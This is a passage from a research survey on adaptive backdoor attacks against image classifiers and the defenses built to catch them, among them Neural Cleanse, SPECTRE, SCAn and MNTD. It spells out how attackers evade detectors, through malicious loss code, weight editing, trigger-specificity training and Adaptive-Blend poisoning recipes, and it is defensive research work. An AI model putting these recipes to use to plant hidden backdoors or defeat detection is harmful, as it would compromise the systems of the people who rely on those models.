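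A fairer test could look like the one in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022), which proposes a later filter. The attacker knows the defense and can see all the training data, but has no access to the network the defender will use to compute representations, so the attacker trains a surrogate and optimizes the trigger against that. The paper excludes attackers who control the defense process itself, on the grounds that they could always succeed.

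Tan and Shokri's models show that a network can have a working backdoor without a usable spectral signature. Tran and colleagues had presented these signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks and as a barrier to designing undetectable ones. It was still unclear whether poisoned data alone could lead ordinary training to produce such a network, a question Qi and colleagues took up in 2022.

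### Defenders who receive a finished model

The objection doesn't apply to the pruning results or to detectors that examine finished models, because both kinds of defense start from a model somebody else may have trained.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested Tan and Shokri's attack against one of these, MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for the input that gives this class the largest lead over the others, and it raises an alarm if one class stands out. It doesn't compare the latent representations of clean and triggered images, so the evasion term wasn't aimed at it, but it still detected none of the ten backdoored models. An improved version, which steers the search away from each class's genuine features, detected 40%, compared with 96% of ordinary BadNets models. So the attack seems to work against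 some defenses it wasn't designed for.

Defenses that inspect the weights may be harder to evade this way. Xu and colleagues found that attacks designed to hide in the latent representation still tend to concentrate the backdoor in a few prominent neurons, which newer pruning and fine-tuning methods can find or repair. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten other attacks leave in the image, the latent representation and the weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three. Attacks that left smaller traces in the latent representation tended to leave smaller ones in the weights, but the rank correlation was only 0.42 within a dataset. An attacker who expects a scan of the weights would probably need a separate evasion term for it.

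## Neural Cleanse against attackers who control code or weights (2019 to 2024)

The pruning step that Tan and Shokri attacked comes at the end of Neural Cleanse, a defense that is mostly a detector for finished models. Wang, Yao and colleagues designed it in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) for a user who receives a model from a contractor or downloads it from a stranger. The user has the model, some correctly labeled images and enough computing power to run tests. The attacker may have planted the backdoor during training or added it afterwards. This threat model therefore includes attackers who rewrite the loss or edit the weights, whereas the data filters' threat model did not.

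### The smallest patch that forces a class

Suppose a trigger *T* sends every image to class *t*. Anyone who wants to push all images into *t* can simply use the trigger, so they never need to change more of the image than it covers:

δ(t) ≤ |T|

Here δ(t) is the size of the smallest change that moves every image into class *t*. The other classes have no such shortcut, and forcing images into them usually takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is abnormally easy to force:

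1. Treat one class *t* as the suspected target.
2. Search for a mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, with a color for each pixel. They turn an image *x* into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and 0 leaves it alone.
3. Choose *m* and Δ to minimize L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m| over the clean images. The first term is the model's classification loss for class *t*, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that the patch forces more than 99% of the images into *t*.
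4. Do the same for every other class and compare the sizes of the masks.

This is trigger inversion. To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues take the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

index = | |m| − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2.

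For example, suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 50, 55, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70, 74 and 78. The median is 63 and the MAD is 7.5, so the first class has an index of 51 / 11.1 = 4.6 and the second only 1.2. An attacker could get the first class to pass by increasing its mask size to 42, which would lower its index to 1.9, even though the mask would still be the smallest of the ten.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. Neural Cleanse was less precise at identifying the target class. In a backdoored model with 1,283 classes,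 it flagged the right one and 23 others.

Neural Cleanse often recovered patches that were not the attacker's triggers. On MNIST, the recovered mask had a size of 12, while the real trigger had a size of 16. In one of the face models, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a working patch of size 311 in a different part of the image. Ordinary backdoors evidently respond to many patterns besides the attacker's trigger, which makes the search easier.

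An attacker can therefore evade Neural Cleanse by using a large trigger, by letting the backdoor fail on some of the images, or by keeping a small, reliable trigger and stopping the search from finding it. Wang and colleagues considered attackers who adapt, including one who restricts the trigger to certain classes of input, but not one who runs Neural Cleanse during training.

### The defender's search inside the training loop

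*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who tampers only with code. The attacker gets a malicious change into the function that computes the loss in a library other people use for training. The victim then trains on trusted data, on their own machines. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular libraries and found that the automated tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

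For each batch of training images, the malicious code makes triggered copies with the attacker's label and returns a combined loss:

L = α₀·L_clean + α₁·L_trigger + α₂·L_evade

A contractor who trains the model can try different weights α until the backdoor works. A blind attacker has to write code that chooses them during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which computes the gradient of each loss and picks the weights that minimize

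‖α₀∇L_clean + α₁∇L_trigger + α₂∇L_evade‖²

where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. This stops the loss with the largest gradient from dominating. Suppose there are only two losses, with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). MGDA gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the combined gradient is (0.3, 0.9), and a small step along it reduces both losses at the same rate (0.3 × 3 = 0.9 × 1). With equal weights, the first loss would fall nine times as fast as the second.

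MGDA's measured benefit was modest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted two backdoors in a model that reads two-digit numbers, one that makes it output the sum of the digits and another that makes it output their product. Clean accuracy was 96.0% with MGDA and 94.5% with equal fixed weights, and the two backdoors worked about 95% of the time with MGDA and 93% to 94% without it. However, a blind attacker cannot correct badly chosen weights, and a bad choice might do more harm on a harder task.

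To evade Neural Cleanse, the code runs its search as part of training:

1. Hold the model fixed and update a mask and pattern with the Neural Cleanse loss, using the attacker's target class. The code even copies the ratio between the two parts of this loss from the published implementation.
2. Hold the mask and pattern fixed, put them on the training images, and set L_evade to the model's loss for the *correct* labels.
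3. Combine the three losses, let the victim's optimizer update the model, and start again with the next batch.

Whenever the search makes progress, the model learns to ignore what it found. This process resembles adversarial embedding, but the model trains against the published defense itself instead of a general-purpose discriminator. The attacker's search also takes less computation than the defender's, because the attacker already knows the target class and needs to search only that one. Neural Cleanse has to search every class, which took Wang and colleagues 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 classes (1.3 hours with a shortcut).

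Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet, with a nine-pixel trigger that makes the network label any image "hen". They also attacked two other kinds of defense, SentiNet and gradient shaping. SentiNet looks for a small region of the input that dominates the model's decision, so the evasion term penalizes the model for focusing on the trigger. Gradient shaping clips the training gradients and adds noise to them, so a few unusual examples have little influence. The attack on gradient shaping needs no evasion term, because the malicious code adds the backdoor to every batch.

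| Defense evaded | Clean accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary blind backdoor) | 69.1% | 0.0 points | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse | 68.2% | 0.9 points | 99.94% |
| SentiNet | 68.8% | 0.3 points | 99.97% |
| Gradient shaping | 66.0% | 0.0 points | 99.15% |

(Gradient shaping itself lowers clean accuracy to 66%, with or without the attack.)

Evading Neural Cleanse did not reduce attack success and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The mask Neural Cleanse found in the backdoored model was larger than the one it found in a clean model.

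This seems to conflict with the inequality above, because the trigger still covers nine pixels and works on 99.94% of images, so a mask of about that size should still force the class "hen". The backdoor probably still has the property that Neural Cleanse tries to measure, but the search fails to find it. Gradient descent finds a trigger by improving on partial versions of it, and the evasion term trains the model to ignore those partial versions. If this is right, a defender with a different search method might still find the patch, and the attacker would then have to train against that method too.

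Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared mask sizes between models but did not report an anomaly index across the 1,000 classes. Their evasion term hardens only the target class, so that class's mask might stand out as unusually large, although Neural Cleanse ignores large outliers. They concluded that a blind attacker can evade any known defense, but based this on one defense from each of three families. For filters such as spectral signatures, they cited Tan and Shokri's result and did not run their own attack.

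It is still a fair test of Neural Cleanse, because the attacker has less control than Wang and colleagues allow and needs only public knowledge of the defense.

### Editing weights, and a "limited adversary"

Hong and colleagues, whose handcrafted backdoors got past pruning, go further and do without training. Their attacker starts with an honest model and a small set of ordinary images:

1. Switch off one neuron at a time and list those whose absence costs no accuracy.
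2. In each layer, choose the listed neurons that respond most differently to clean and triggered images, usually 3% to 10% of the layer. Increase their incoming weights until the two sets of responses overlap by less than 1%.
3. In the last layer, increase the weights that connect these neurons to the target class.

This takes a few minutes for a small network and about an hour for a large one. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result. Across four datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96% and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3%.

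Hong and colleagues argue that earlier defenses had studied only "a limited adversary", one who plants backdoors by training on poisoned data and uses small triggers. This is only partly true of Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues' threat model explicitly includes backdoors added after training, but their main detection tests used only two existing attacks, with triggers covering 1% to 7% of the image.

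Against Neural Cleanse, Hong and colleagues took the two simplest ways out, a larger trigger and a less reliable backdoor. They used MNIST models with a checkerboard trigger and ran the detector five times on each:

- With a trigger larger than 12 × 12 pixels, the detection rate was 10% or less and the ASR stayed above 98%.
- With an 8 × 8 trigger, lowering the ASR to 93% brought the detection rate to zero.
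- With a 4 × 4 trigger, the size Wang and colleagues had used, they report a 46% reduction in the ASR. (Elsewhere they put the sacrifice at 10% to 30%.)

How practical evasion is therefore depends heavily on the size of the trigger. A 12 × 12 square covers 18% of an MNIST image, which is fine for an attacker who submits digital files but harder for one who has to put a sticker on a stop sign. It's also not clear that editing weights helped much here. An ordinary BadNets attacker can choose a bigger trigger or accept an ASR below 100%, so the result is more informative about the assumptions in Neural Cleanse than about handcrafting.

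A different test suggests that handcrafting itself makes triggers harder to reconstruct. Hong and colleagues used another method to reconstruct triggers from backdoored models, then checked whether the reconstructed patterns worked. In fully connected networks, the patterns worked on 44% to 97% of images when the backdoor came from poisoning, but on no more than 19% when it was handcrafted. The gap was smaller in convolutional networks, and it almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 because reconstruction worked badly for both kinds of backdoor.

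Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors had only a slight advantage over ordinary poisoned ones against fine-tuning, since both mostly survived it. On CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger, for example, the ASR after fine-tuning was 88% for the handcrafted backdoor and 82% for the poisoned one. With a watermark trigger, the poisoned backdoor did better, at 96% to 92%. Fine-tuning also restored some of the clean accuracy lost to handcrafting, so an attacker could fine-tune the model before delivering it.

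Hong and colleagues conclude that no defense can find arbitrary backdoors in an arbitrary network, just as no automatic tool can find every malicious function in a compiled program. They also believe that for any single backdoored network, some defense could detect the backdoor. Their experiments don't prove either claim, but they give a reason to check how a model was made instead of only inspecting the result. Hong and colleagues suggest that a contractor could supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the agreed training procedure, though this is currently hard because training on modern hardware is not exactly repeatable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a similar check for malicious code. Each extra loss term requires another pass through the network, so the victim could compare the sequence of computations at every training step with a signed reference copy.

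Other attackers accept a far larger drop in ASR. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) further trained an ordinary backdoored model on triggered images with their correct labels, until the trigger worked on only a small share of images. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors classified the resulting models as clean. The attacker keeps a copy of the model and uses it to look for inputs that still produce the target class.

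A backdoor this weak may not be worth planting, because an attacker with a copy of a clean model can already make adversarial examples for it. Riaz and Yu answer that triggered inputs need substantially fewer optimization steps on their backdoored models than comparable inputs need on clean ones. The backdoor therefore speeds up a different attack, and a defender might reasonably accept that.

### Backdoors that ignore near misses

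*On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) objects to evasions that rely on an unusual trigger, because an attacker can trivially get past a detector by using a kind of backdoor or trigger it was never meant to cover. A test within the detector's own threat model is more informative, so the paper restricts its attacker to the simplest trigger, a small white square, and requires an attack success rate above 97%. These requirements rule out large checkerboard triggers and unreliable backdoors.

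The method combines two changes to training, which the paper calls trigger specificity enhancement and training regulation. With them, the same approach evaded three detectors that look for quite different symptoms:

- Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch.
- ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and checks whether one of them pushes the output toward a single class.
- MNTD, which trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

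The method won second prize in the evasive track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used these three detectors. It also evaded two newer detectors, FeatureRE and Beatrix. Its ASR stayed above 97%, so evading detection lowered it by at most three percentage points. Most ordinary backdoors don't reach 100% either. Wang and colleagues' BadNets models, for example, had ASRs between 97.0% and 99.9%.

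Trigger specificity means that the backdoor responds to the exact trigger and not to patterns that resemble it. To achieve this, attackers usually take the clean images with true labels and the triggered images with the target label, and add images that have a slightly altered trigger but keep their true labels. If the trigger is a white 4 × 4 square, a square with a few pixels missing should then have no effect. This removes the near misses that guided Wang and colleagues' search, and it should have much the same effect as the evasion term in the blind attack without requiring the attacker to run the detector. *BELT* (2023) exploits the same weakness against seven defenses and reports almost no loss of attack success.

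Training a backdoor for specificity can lower its ASR and still fail to evade detection. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) introduces a trigger-inversion detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after a user has adapted it to a new task. The paper tests the detector against an attacker who knows about it and trains with the three kinds of image. The ASR was 30% to 40% lower on average than in the ordinary version of the attack, and the detector still found the backdoors reliably. The attacker in this test chose the altered triggers by guessing what the search would find. A harder test would follow Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov by running the CLIP-Inspector search during training and using the patterns it actually produced.

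## Latent separability (2022): a defense-aware attacker who can only poison data

Tan and Shokri evaded two data filters, but they did so by training the network themselves. In 2022, Qi and colleagues examined whether an attacker who can only alter data could also evade such filters. Their attack targeted the assumption behind both filters, which they call *latent separability*. Under this assumption, when a network trains on poisoned data, the examples labeled with the target class form two clusters in the latent representation, one poisoned and one clean, while the examples of any other class form a single cluster.

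On CIFAR-10, the assumption held for all nine existing attacks that Qi and colleagues examined. They offer two explanations. The first is that the network responds unusually strongly to the trigger. If the features of a truck add 10 points to the network's score for "truck", the trigger must add more than 10 points to the score for "airplane" for the truck to be classified as an airplane. No genuine airplane produces such a response, so the poisoned images end up separate from the clean ones. The second explanation is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut. Recognizing objects and detecting the trigger are unrelated tasks, so the network need not represent them alike.

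Tan and Shokri's evasion term can't help a poison-only attacker, because the victim doesn't train with it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives this as the reason its defense cut a similar attack's success rate from 81% to 2%. A poison-only attacker has to get the same effect from images and labels alone.

### Two stronger filters

By 2022 the family included two newer filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, with nearly perfect published results.

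In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) broke activation clustering with their own poison-only attack and then designed SCAn. In this attack, called targeted contamination (TaCT), the trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker mislabels triggered images from that class and adds "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. On GTSRB, activation clustering could detect 95% of the poisoned classes only at a false-positive rate of 77.5%.

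SCAn compares each class with the others. It treats a latent representation as r = μ + e, where μ is the identity of the class (which person a face belongs to, for example) and e is variation, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small clean dataset, then computes for each class

J = 2·log(P(representations | two identities) / P(representations | one identity))

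A class with an unusually high J probably contains two kinds of images under one label. Against TaCT on GTSRB, SCAn had a false-positive rate of 0.15% at the same detection rate.

Tang and colleagues also attacked SCAn adaptively. They searched for a trigger that would lower J, retraining the network at every step. After 10,000 steps and a month of computing, J had not fallen meaningfully. But the search changed only the trigger's pixels and kept TaCT's way of labeling the poison.

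*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixes a weakness in spectral signatures, which checks only the direction in which a class varies most. Suppose 3% of a class is poison, 4 units away from the clean average in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.5. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 0.25 to about 0.72. If clean images have a standard deviation of 5 in some other direction, the variance there is 25, so spectral signatures checks that direction instead of the one that separates the poison.

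SPECTRE first estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean data, using statistics that a minority of poisoned examples can't distort much. It then rescales every representation *h*:

h′ = Σ^(−1/2)·(h − μ)

Clean data now has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the poison is 8 standard deviations away and raises the variance to about 2.9, so it stands out. SPECTRE scores examples along several such directions and removes the highest scorers. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, spectral signatures failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount tested.

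### Changing the labels and the triggers

Qi and colleagues' attack changes the poison in three ways:

1. Some triggered images keep their correct labels.
2. The trigger is weaker in the training data than at test time.
3. The trigger varies from one training image to the next.

For a triggered image with true label *y* and target class *t*, the labeling rule is

label = *t* with probability 1 − η, and *y* with probability η

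where η is the *conservatism ratio*. The mislabeled images are the *payload*, and the correctly labeled ones are *regularization* images.

The blended version, Adaptive-Blend, uses η = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the attacker takes 300 of the 50,000 training images, from all classes. The Hello Kitty pattern is cut into 16 pieces, and the attacker blends a random half of them into each image at 15% opacity. The attacker labels 150 of these images "airplane" and keeps the original labels on the other 150, so payload makes up about 3% of the airplane class. To use the backdoor at test time, the attacker blends the whole pattern into an image at 20% opacity. Where the pattern has a brightness of 200, an image pixel of brightness 100 rises to 115 under a training piece and to 120 under the test trigger. Averaged over the whole image, the test trigger is about 2.7 times as strong as the training one, because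 it is more opaque and covers twice the area.

Adaptive-Patch uses η = 2/3, with 150 payload and 300 regularization images. Each image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and at test time the attacker applies two of the patches at full opacity.

The regularization images work against both causes of separation, because a network that responded overwhelmingly to the trigger or used it as a shortcut would misclassify them. Since the attacker assigned the labels at random, the network can fit these images only by combining the trigger with other details of each image, which should bring the payload closer to ordinary images. In TaCT, by contrast, the network can learn the simple rule that the trigger counts only on the source class.

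The regularization images also weaken the backdoor, because many of the training images with the trigger have the correct label. The stronger trigger used at test time compensates for this. Varying the trigger helps to scatter the payload images so that they don't form a compact cluster of their own.

No part of the attack was entirely new. In 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues had used a fainter trigger in training than at test time, and Hayase and colleagues had tested SPECTRE against an attack that puts one of several pixels on each poisoned training image and all of them on the test image.

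### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Every attack used 150 mislabeled images, or 0.3% of the training set, and TaCT also used 150 cover images. Each cell below gives the share of mislabeled poison removed, the share of clean images removed, and the ASR after retraining, all in percent and averaged over three runs.

| Filter | BadNets | Blended | TaCT | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
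|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ASR only) | 99.9 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 4.2 / 1.3 | 53.8 / 4.4 / 58.6 | 62.9 / 4.3 / 96.4 | 13.3 / 4.5 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 4.5 / 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 100 / 7.1 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 / 87.8 | 33.1 / 5.4 / 65.2 | 0 / 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 3.5 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 / 87.8 | 100 / 4.9 / 0.5 | 0 / 1.2 / 78.2 | 0 / 0 / 97.5 |
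| SPECTRE | 100 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 0.2 / 5.7 | 100 / 0.2 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 0.5 / 69.0 | 0 / 0.5 / 94.8 |

Both adaptive attacks survived all four filters, and clean accuracy never fell below 91.4%, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images can change a filter's results considerably, so Qi and colleagues trained with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

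SPECTRE provides the clearest evidence of the effect of adaptation, because it caught nearly all of the static poison and almost none of the adaptive poison. Activation clustering and SCAn did not weaken even the plain blended attack, which also kept an ASR of 59% after spectral signatures, so these filters' failures against Adaptive-Blend are weak evidence about adaptation. Spectral signatures has particular difficulty with low poisoning rates. With 3% poison, the theorem of Tran and colleagues guarantees success only if the clusters are about 14 standard deviations apart.

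Qi and colleagues also ran an attack that is a better comparison for Adaptive-Patch than BadNets, which uses a different patch. This attack used the same four patches as Adaptive-Patch but no regularization images. SCAn removed 92% of its payload and SPECTRE removed 95%, but neither removed any of Adaptive-Patch's payload. Qi and colleagues also checked whether the adaptive attacks benefited from altering more images in total. Static attacks with 300 mislabeled images were no harder for SPECTRE, which removed at least 98.7% of those images.

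### Other datasets and networks

The next table covers GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The second column gives mislabeled poison, then correctly labeled poison, as shares of the training set. The filter columns give the percentage of mislabeled poison and the percentage of clean images that each filter removed.

| Dataset and attack | Poison | ASR without defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
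|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, blended | 0.3% + 0 | 86.4% | 70.9 / 17.8 | 84.8 / 6.9 | 0 / 3.6 | 0 / 0.1 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% + 0.3% | 82.2% | 43.0 / 17.9 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 2.3 | 0 / 0.1 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.5% + 0 | 99.5% | 100 / 25.2 | 97.7 / 2.3 | 99.2 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.3 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 0.5% + 1.0% | 63.1% | 74.4 / 25.4 | 0 / 0.3 | 35.6 / 4.6 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Imagenette, blended | 0.3% + 0 | 93.1% | 21.4 / 4.4 | 0 / 3.2 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0.1 |
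| Imagenette, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% + 0.3% | 60.8% | 7.1 / 4.4 | 0 / 3.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| Imagenette, static patch | 1.0% + 0 | 98.3% | 70.2 / 14.4 | 0 / 2.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 9.9 |
| Imagenette, Adaptive-Patch | 1.0% + 2.0% | 85.7% | 14.9 / 15.0 | 0 / 2.5 | 0 / 2.7 | 0 / 1.5 |

The Imagenette results are similar to the CIFAR-10 ones. The GTSRB results are less consistent, because SPECTRE missed the plain blended attack there too. Spectral signatures also removed 74% of Adaptive-Patch's payload, along with a quarter of the clean images. Qi and colleagues don't report ASR after filtering for these two datasets, so it isn't clear whether the Adaptive-Patch backdoor would have survived.

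Larger networks also gave mixed results on CIFAR-10. With VGG-16, spectral signatures removed more than half of the payload in both adaptive attacks, while the other three filters removed none. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) repeated the Adaptive-Blend test on a related network, and the attack evaded all four filters again.

### Which parts the attack needs

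Qi and colleagues took Adaptive-Blend apart and ran the variants against SPECTRE on CIFAR-10:

| Variant | ASR before | Payload removed | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, 150 payload and 150 regularization images | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| No regularization images | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 regularization images | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 300 regularization images | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
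| Same full trigger in training and at test time | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Plain blended attack with only 50 poisoned images | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% |

More regularization images hide the payload better but weaken the backdoor. Without the stronger test trigger, the attack success rate is 52%, about what one would expect from a network that saw the trigger with the target label half the time. Using less poison isn't enough on its own to avoid detection, since SPECTRE still found 84% of 50 blended images.

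The attack also depends on the number of payload images. With 50, Adaptive-Blend's ASR was only 18%. With 1,000, the trigger was so common that the network learned a strong response to it despite the regularization, and the filters began to detect the poison. An attacker therefore has to get the number roughly right without seeing the victim's network, though a surrogate network could help.

### Defenses that still worked

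Qi and colleagues also tried defenses that don't look for clusters. Neural Cleanse found and removed the Adaptive-Patch backdoor, leaving an ASR of 2%, but Adaptive-Blend's ASR was still 72%. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the network to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean data, cut the two attacks' ASRs to 20% and 10%, respectively, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

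STRIP, a filter for incoming inputs, mixes each input with clean images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. It caught 99.9% of the inputs with Adaptive-Patch triggers, with a false positive rate of 10%. An attacker who used only one patch could reduce the detection rate to 5%, but then the backdoor worked on only 26% of images.

Xu and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend with far more poisoned data, 5% of the training set. Two newer methods based on fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 1% and 7%, while a pruning method that deletes unusually sensitive neurons left it at 99.6%.

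Even the cluster-based filters did better with a different network. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues later replaced ResNet-20 with ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE now caught 90% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 78% of Adaptive-Patch's. It also removed 2.0% of the clean images, up from 0.5%, so part of the gain may come from removing more images overall. On GTSRB it caught neither attack, although this time it caught 99% of the plain blended poison.

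The same paper proposes confusion training, which relies on the attacker being unable to change the data once the defender has it. The defender trains on the suspect data together with clean images that get new, random wrong labels at every step. The network can no longer learn what an airplane looks like, but it can still learn the trigger, so the suspect images whose given labels it still predicts are probably poison. This caught 94% to 98% of the payload in both attacks on both datasets, with false-positive rates below 4%. However, Qi and colleagues had built Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch to evade clustering, so they are static attacks against confusion training.

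### One counterexample for a whole family

Most of the adaptive attacks described so far targeted one defense at a time. Qi and colleagues tested the same poison against all four filters, and their attack doesn't use any filter's code or score. In the grid of attackers, theirs is one who knows the kind of defense but not its settings. An attacker who ran SPECTRE on a surrogate could also tune the opacity and the number of images, so a filter's success against Adaptive-Blend doesn't show that it would catch the strongest poison-only attack.

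A weak attacker is enough to refute the assumption that every poison-only backdoor produces separate clusters. Adaptive-Blend is a counterexample, which matters for any filter that relies on such clusters, including future ones. The result doesn't rank the filters, however. Spectral signatures would rank first of the four on the adaptive columns for CIFAR-10 alone, since it removed 10% to 13% of the payload. But it always removes a fixed quota of images, and it did much worse than SPECTRE against the static attacks.

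The counterexample doesn't rule out a weaker assumption, that poisoned and clean images still differ in some way. When Qi and colleagues gave a linear classifier labels showing which images were poisoned, it still found a difference between the two groups, and they leave open whether a poison-only attacker could eliminate it. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with the weights and enough labeled examples can reconstruct any trigger rule installed purely through poisoned labels, which limits how well an attacker can hide the trigger itself. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still treat latent separability as the basic difference between backdoored and clean models, but criticize earlier methods for measuring it with clusters or distances. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that strong attacks break the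 separation and examines the influence of training examples instead.

The assumption can also fail without an adaptive attacker. *FLARE* (2024) found no clear separation in most layers of a network containing a version of the WaNet backdoor with many target classes.

A defense that doesn't assume latent separability needs another assumption about the structure of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without one, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Regularization images weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, so an attack like Qi and colleagues' would be an obvious test of that assumption too.

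## The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022): who moves last

Adaptive-Blend beat four earlier filters, and a later defense, confusion training, beat Adaptive-Blend. The side that moves last has an advantage because it can still make changes after the other side has finished. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition with a $50,000 prize pool, set the order of moves in its rules. Its main detector was MNTD, whose inventors had already run into the same problem.

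### A detector trained on thousands of models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, turned backdoor detection into an ordinary classification problem in which every training example is a whole network. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), needs a small clean dataset and the output probabilities of the suspect model:

1. Train many stand-in networks, called shadow models, on the clean data. Leave half of them clean and give each of the others a backdoor with a random trigger and target class.
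2. Choose *k* query inputs X = {x₁, …, x_k}. Feed them to each shadow model f_i and join the outputs into one vector, R_i(X) = [f_i(x₁), …, f_i(x_k)].
3. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to tell from this vector whether the model has a backdoor. Adjust the queries at the same time, by minimizing Σ L(META(R_i(X); θ), b_i) over both X and the meta-classifier's weights θ, where b_i is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one.
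4. Feed the tuned queries to the suspect model and read the meta-classifier's score.

With ten queries and ten classes, each model is represented by a list of 100 numbers. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models per task, and MNTD's AUROC averaged over 97% in tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. MNTD also detected some attacks that the shadow models did not include. For example, its AUROC was above 98% when the trigger shifted every class to the next one instead of to a single target.

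They then attacked MNTD themselves. Their attacker controls training and has the meta-classifier's weights and the tuned queries, so the evasion term is simply the meta-classifier's score:

L = L_train + λ·META(R_f(X); θ)

With λ = 1, the backdoored models always evaded MNTD, at a negligible cost in clean accuracy and ASR.

To counter adaptive attackers, MNTD-robust gives the meta-classifier random weights, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each inspection, after the attacker has delivered the model. The attacker can still draw a different set of weights, tune queries to match, and train the model against that copy of the detector. Under this attack, MNTD-robust's AUROC averaged 89% across nine tests, ranging from 76% to 97%, compared with 96% without an adaptive attacker.

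Plain MNTD failed when the attacker moved last. MNTD-robust recovered most of the loss by giving the defender one more move, a random draw. But the attacker in this test prepared for only one draw. Xu, Wang and colleagues did not run the harder test, in which the attacker trains against many draws at once.

### Two hundred networks from each attacker

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe the competition and its results. One track asked for *evasive trojans*, backdoored networks that are hard to detect:

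1. The organizers publish 200 clean MNIST networks and 200 attack specifications, each with a trigger and a target class.
2. The attacker trains one network per specification, by any method, and submits all 200.
3. The server rejects the submission if the average ASR is below 97%.
4. The server runs three detectors on the submitted networks and on clean networks that the attacker has never had. The attacker's score is the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score wins.

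The fixed specifications prevent attackers from using a bigger trigger or a less reliable backdoor. To score well, an attacker must also fool every detector, because only the best detector's result counts.

One of the three detectors uses accuracy. Another stamps random triggers on images and averages the network's predictions. A clean network should spread its predictions over all ten digits, but a backdoor that responds to many patterns shifts the average toward the target class.

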